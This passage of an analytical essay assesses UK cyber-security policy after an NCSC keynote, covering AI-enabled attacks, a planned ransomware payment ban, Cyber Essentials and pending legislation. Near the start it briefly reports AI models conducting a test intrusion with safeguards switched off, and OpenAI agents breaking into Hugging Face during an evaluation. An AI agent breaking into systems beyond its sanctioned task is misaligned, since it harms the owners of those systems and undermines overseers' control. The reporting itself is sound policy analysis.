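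The conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, no one was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A real security team might have noticed the intrusion and stopped it. With the extra access, the models may also have skipped part of the first stage, so "end-to-end" slightly overstates what they did. But real intruders often start with a stolen password, and many organisations have no one monitoring their networks overnight.

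Outside such simulations, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 while they were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation.

The forecast has held up fairly well so far on what hostile groups would do, since no one has publicly documented a criminal or state attack that was both advanced and free of human direction. But it already looks too cautious about what AI would be able to do, with a year still to run if "to 2027" includes 2027. "Unlikely" left a chance of roughly one in three, so a single surprise doesn't prove the analysts wrong. However, they gave no probability when they said skilled attackers would need to stay involved, and AISI's result makes that claim hard to defend.

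The NCSC has since changed its tone. In November 2026 it published a successor assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), with projections to 2028. The title of its blog post a month later, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), is much blunter than anything in the May 2025 assessment.

### Horne on AI in 2026

At the next CYBERUK, in April 2026, Horne put less emphasis on attackers and defenders having the same tools and more on neglected maintenance. ADS Advance's *UK urged to take AI cyber threats seriously* (2026) quotes him as saying that frontier AI (the most advanced models) was "rapidly enabling discovery and exploitation of existing vulnerabilities at scale". It would expose software companies that ship code with serious flaws, and organisations that are slow to install fixes or replace old systems. He still thought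 AI could be a "net positive" for defence, but for that to happen, he said, "we must embrace it, secure it and shape it".

The following week, on the FBI podcast, he explained how both could be true. In the long run, developers can use AI to remove flaws from software before they sell it. But software already in use never went through that process. As companies check it with AI, they will find many flaws, and their customers will have to install the fixes "at scale and at pace". Horne called this a "short-term bump" on the way to a better future.

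This is better than the tennis match analogy because it accounts for change over time, but "bump" may be too gentle a word. Every fix also reveals to attackers where a flaw was, so the clean-up gives them opportunities while adding to defenders' work. Organisations that can't keep up may not reach the better future for years if they still run the old software.

ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks* quotes Horne as saying in his June 2026 RUSI lecture that it is "highly likely" that attackers will use AI against known vulnerabilities in CNI's legacy technology by 2028. The Record's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure* (2026) also has "highly likely". RUSI's own summary has "likely", and adds that attackers will do this "at scale". On the yardstick, "highly likely" means 80–90% and "likely" means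 55–75%. Horne almost certainly said "highly likely", since ITPro was quoting him directly and RUSI was paraphrasing. The words "at scale" are not in the sentence ITPro quotes, and may be RUSI's addition.

In 2025 the NCSC had already said it was highly likely that faster exploitation of known flaws would add to the threat to critical national infrastructure by 2027, so the judgement was less new than the headlines suggested.

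When Horne launched the NCSC's annual review in November, he again blamed old flaws. Constantin quotes him as saying that "for decades we have collectively got away with tech on the cheap". According to Martin, he also said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Installing these fixes is a lot of extra work for a hospital or water company with a small IT team, even if no one attacks it.

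## What organisations were asked to do, and how they responded

In Manchester and since, Horne has recommended resilience, which means being able to recover from attacks as well as resist them. NCC Group reports that his practical advice in the keynote was to control what one can and prepare for the rest. A company can control how fast it updates its software and who has access to its files. It has much less control over whether intruders break into a supplier, so it needs a plan for working without that supplier.

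Prevention is only part of resilience. A company with excellent defences can still go out of business after one successful attack if it has never tried to restore its backups.

In December 2024 Horne urged organisations to stop seeing security as merely a "compliance function". A company can satisfy a regulator, auditor or customer without being ready for an attack. David Koh, Singapore's cyber security chief, told the CYBERUK conference in Manchester that laws were necessary but that regulated firms tend to "meet the baseline and don't go beyond".

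### Four weeks without computers

Suppose ransomware shuts down a food wholesaler's computers for four weeks. That is realistic, since M&S took no online orders for more than six weeks in 2025. The wholesaler normally makes £500,000 a week after paying for its stock. The table uses invented figures to show how much it would lose depending on how it had prepared.

| Preparation | Weeks without IT | Sales kept meanwhile | Loss |
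|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0% | £2 million |
| Practised ordering by phone and paper | 4 | 40% | £1.2 million |
| Tested offline backups | 1.5 | 0% | £750,000 |
| Both | 1.5 | 40% | £450,000 |

Backups shorten the shutdown after an attack, and paper ordering makes each week of it cheaper, but neither prevents the attack. Organisations can prevent attacks with measures such as prompt updates, a second login step besides the password, and a help desk that calls employees back on a known number before resetting anything. An alert from the NCSC's Early Warning service can also prevent the shutdown if it arrives in time.

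If the chance of such an attack is 5% a year, the unprepared wholesaler would lose an average of £100,000 a year. Halving the chance saves £50,000, while backups and paper ordering together save £77,500. Doing all of this reduces the expected loss to about £11,000. Averages also understate the value of preparation, because a firm with £1 million in the bank can survive a £450,000 loss but not a £2 million one. But backups don't stop criminals from using or publishing data they have already copied.

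The NCSC's *Disruptive cyber attacks*, a collection of guidance, covers recovery, preparation for future incidents and ways to make them less likely.

The wholesaler's calculation leaves out everyone else's losses, such as those of the shops it supplies. A board that considers only its own company's losses will probably spend less on security than would be best for the country. This is a good reason for Horne's request that organisations respond "as a movement". He also pointed out that companies are interconnected, and an intruder who can't get into a well-defended company may get in through its payroll provider. But the word "movement" is too vague for a finance director to act on.

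In his June 2026 lecture at RUSI, Horne went further and argued that cyber security should be treated as a "contest" to be fought and no longer as a "risk" to be managed and tolerated. The Record points out that the NCSC's own Cyber Assessment Framework opens with an objective called "managing security risk". Horne has a point, because attackers look for weak targets and the 5% in the example would change with what other firms do. But a company still needs some estimate of risk to decide how much to spend.

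### Cyber Essentials

The most concrete item in the keynote was Cyber Essentials, which has five basic controls:

- **Firewalls** block internet connections that the organisation doesn't need.
- **Secure configuration** means changing default passwords and removing unused accounts and software.
- **Security update management** means installing fixes for serious flaws within 14 days and getting rid of unsupported software.
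- **User access control** gives people only the access their jobs require, and adds a second login step for cloud services.
- **Malware protection** stops harmful programs from running.

For the basic certificate, an organisation answers a questionnaire and an assessor reviews the answers. Cyber Essentials Plus adds a technical test.

The evidence officials usually cite is that organisations with the controls make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. The controls probably account for only part of that difference, because firms careful enough to get certified are likely to be careful in other ways too.

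The 14-day rule is a better argument for the scheme. If attackers can exploit a flaw five days after the fix comes out, a firm that meets the deadline is exposed for at most nine days, compared with 38 days for a firm that takes the median 43 days to apply it.

The scheme has two large gaps. The controls deal mainly with machines and accounts, so they give little protection against a caller who talks a help desk into resetting a password, as reportedly happened at M&S and the Co-op. Backups are recommended but not among the five controls, so a certified wholesaler could still lose its computers for the full four weeks.

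Many organisations would also struggle to follow the advice. ISC2 cites a government finding that 44% of British organisations lack the skills for the scheme's basic tasks. Faster updating costs money too. On the FBI podcast, Kathryn Sherman, the bureau's cyber attaché in London, said companies would find devices too old to keep and might have to take critical applications offline.

### Ransom payments

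Horne's aim is to end ransom payments. A gang's average income from an attack is the share of victims who pay multiplied by the average ransom, so if nobody pays, every attack loses money. But a single victim often has good reason to pay. The wholesaler, losing £500,000 a week, might think a £300,000 ransom cheap, but paying it would help fund an attack on someone else. A ban takes that choice away from all the victims it covers.

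The Home Office had consulted on a partial ban on ransomware payments earlier in 2025. On 3 December 2026 the government said in the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) that it would go ahead. The ban would cover critical national infrastructure providers and the public sector, including hospitals, schools and councils. It is not yet law, and ministers plan to include it in the National Security Bill.

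Whether a partial ban on ransom payments deters attackers depends on what they know about their victims. Suppose an attack costs a gang £10,000 and a quarter of victims pay £200,000, which leaves an average profit of £40,000 per attack. If the ban covers a fifth of the likely victims and the gang can't tell which, the share who pay falls to 20% and the average profit to £30,000. The gang would carry on, and would still hit some victims that aren't allowed to pay.

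Criminals can easily recognise a school or a hospital, so the ban could make those less attractive targets, though gangs might then attack other businesses more. Infrastructure companies are harder to recognise, and for security reasons the government won't publish a list of them. Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, reports that the government did not answer the question of how a ban would deter gangs that can't tell whether a victim is allowed to pay. He adds that experts had questioned whether a partial ban would change which victims criminals choose, because ransomware attacks are largely opportunistic.

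A ban could also hurt the victims. A hospital without working backups would have to rebuild its systems while patients waited, and a private infrastructure company might go bankrupt. Some victims would be tempted to pay secretly through a middleman, and the police would then learn less about the gangs. The best way to protect victims is to make sure they can recover without paying. The government says £90 million will support the ban, but that money is for small and medium-sized businesses, most of which the ban doesn't cover.

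Mandatory reporting is meant to reduce secrecy about ransomware attacks. Medium and large organisations would have to report an attack within 72 hours of discovering it, and again after 28 days. Smaller ones could report voluntarily, as more than 300 businesses did in the past year. An organisation that has broken the ban would still have a strong reason not to report an attack.

The plan is weaker than the one the government committed to developing in 2025. Under the 2025 plan, victims outside the ban would have had to tell officials before paying, so that the government could block payments that breached sanctions. According to Martin, the new announcement doesn't mention this requirement, and victims would disclose payments only afterwards. Britain has sanctioned 63 Russian-speaking ransomware criminals since 2024, and paying them is already illegal. A company in a hurry may not know whom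 it is paying, and under the new plan officials would have no chance to warn it beforehand.

### Approval, and the problem of incentives

The security industry liked the speech. Monika Radclyffe, a senior director at Plexal, found Horne's remarks about a movement "encouraging", and NCC Group and ISC2 both built their accounts of the conference around his themes. All three organisations have a commercial interest in the subject, since Plexal works with the NCSC, NCC Group sells security services and ISC2 offers professional certifications. They may well be right, but their approval is weak evidence of whether a manufacturer with a tight budget would do anything differently.

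Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, made the more serious criticism at the same conference, though he did not aim it at Horne. He said the market does not "support and reward those companies that build secure products", and that without clear incentives "we repeat for the next 40 years what we've done to date".

His argument applies especially to software. A buyer can compare prices and features but usually can't tell how carefully a company checked its code. A company that spends six more months looking for flaws releases its product later and may have to charge more, so a careless competitor gets the sale. If the cheaper product lets an intruder in, the customer bears most of the cost.

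The speech relied mainly on persuasion, but by Horne's own account, too few organisations had acted on years of free NCSC advice. Another speech was unlikely to persuade the rest, although seeing M&S in trouble may have frightened some directors into action.

Some of the conference's other announcements dealt with this better than the keynote did. ISC2 reports that Jonathon Ellison, the NCSC's director for national resilience, announced test facilities for internet-connected products, which could help buyers identify secure products. NCC Group helped to design the testing method. Japan's deputy national security adviser described a voluntary security label for connected devices that his government promotes through its own purchasing. Such a label addresses Koh's concern by giving manufacturers a reason to go beyond the legal minimum.

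### Codes, laws and pledges

McFadden also promised a Software Security Code of Practice, which the government published in May 2025. It sets out how software companies should build, maintain and support their products securely. It is voluntary, so a company that ignores it risks little unless its customers ask about it.

According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would legally require regulated organisations to send an initial notification within 24 hours of becoming aware of a serious incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. The notifications would go to both the regulators and the NCSC. Digital service providers, data centres and managed service providers (companies that run other firms' IT) would also have to notify customers probably harmed by an incident. The rules would also cover significant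 breaches that hadn't yet disrupted a service, which should give the NCSC a better count of attacks than it has now.

The Bill had not become law by 5 December 2026, nineteen months after the speech. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December.

Late amendments to the UK's cybersecurity bill would let ministers restrict risky technology providers, Townsend (2026) reports in *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure*. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes another amendment, tabled in October, to help the government understand how AI-related incidents happen. Peers also debated making executives personally liable, according to SC Media UK's *UK peers debate personal liability for executives in cybersecurity bill*. Personal liability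 would give the people who set security budgets a much stronger incentive to act than a speech would.

The House of Lords National Resilience Committee thought the Bill would set a useful baseline but that "its scope is limited". It also said that the government "appears complacent" (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). Paddy McGuinness, a former deputy national security adviser, told the committee that the government's plans did not match the severity of the threat. The Bill excludes most of the public sector, even though a senior official in the Government Cyber Unit described "extremely low levels of resilience" there. It would probably cover retailers and carmakers only through their IT suppliers, so it would do little directly to protect against attacks like those on M&S and Jaguar Land Rover.

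The strategy that McFadden promised by the end of 2025 is late as well. Its apparent successor, the National Cyber Action Plan, was due in the summer of 2026, then in mid-November, and ministers now say December. Jarnecki's doubt in October 2025 that policy was moving fast enough looks well founded.

Meanwhile the government kept trying persuasion. In Glasgow in April 2026, Security Minister Dan Jarvis announced a Cyber Resilience Pledge (*Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*, 2026). Companies that sign promise to make cyber security a board responsibility, join Early Warning and require Cyber Essentials of their suppliers. The Cyber Essentials requirement matters most, because a small supplier that ignores the NCSC may listen to a customer that provides a third of its income.

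### Uptake

The Pledge had about 60 signatories when it opened in July 2026, including M&S, Microsoft, Vodafone and the outsourcing company Capita, which had recently suffered large data breaches and received a substantial fine. SC Media's *UK government launches Cyber Resilience Pledge with M&S and Capita signing up* (2026) notes that the Co-op, Harrods and Jaguar Land Rover had not signed, and that the Pledge has no enforcement mechanism. By mid-September more than 140 businesses had signed. That is a small number, but each large signatory may have hundreds of suppliers, so the effect could be much wider if the signatories keep their word.

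The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026) reports a record 61,430 Cyber Essentials certificates in the year to June 2026, up from 59,090 in the year to March. Those two years overlap by nine months, so organisations earned 2,340 more certificates in April to June 2026 than in the same months of 2025, when Horne gave his speech. An average quarter has about 15,000 certificates, so the rise was somewhere between 15% and 20%.

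The increase is progress, but from a low base. Of the 61,430 certificates, 15,185 were for Cyber Essentials Plus, which requires the basic certificate first, so the number of certified organisations is probably closer to 46,000, or about 3% of Britain's roughly 1.4 million businesses with employees. The figures also don't show how much of the increase was due to the speech, to the retail attacks, or to customers who had begun to demand certificates.

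RUSI quotes Horne as saying in his June 2026 lecture there that "far too many significant incidents" were still possible "because the fundamentals are not in place".
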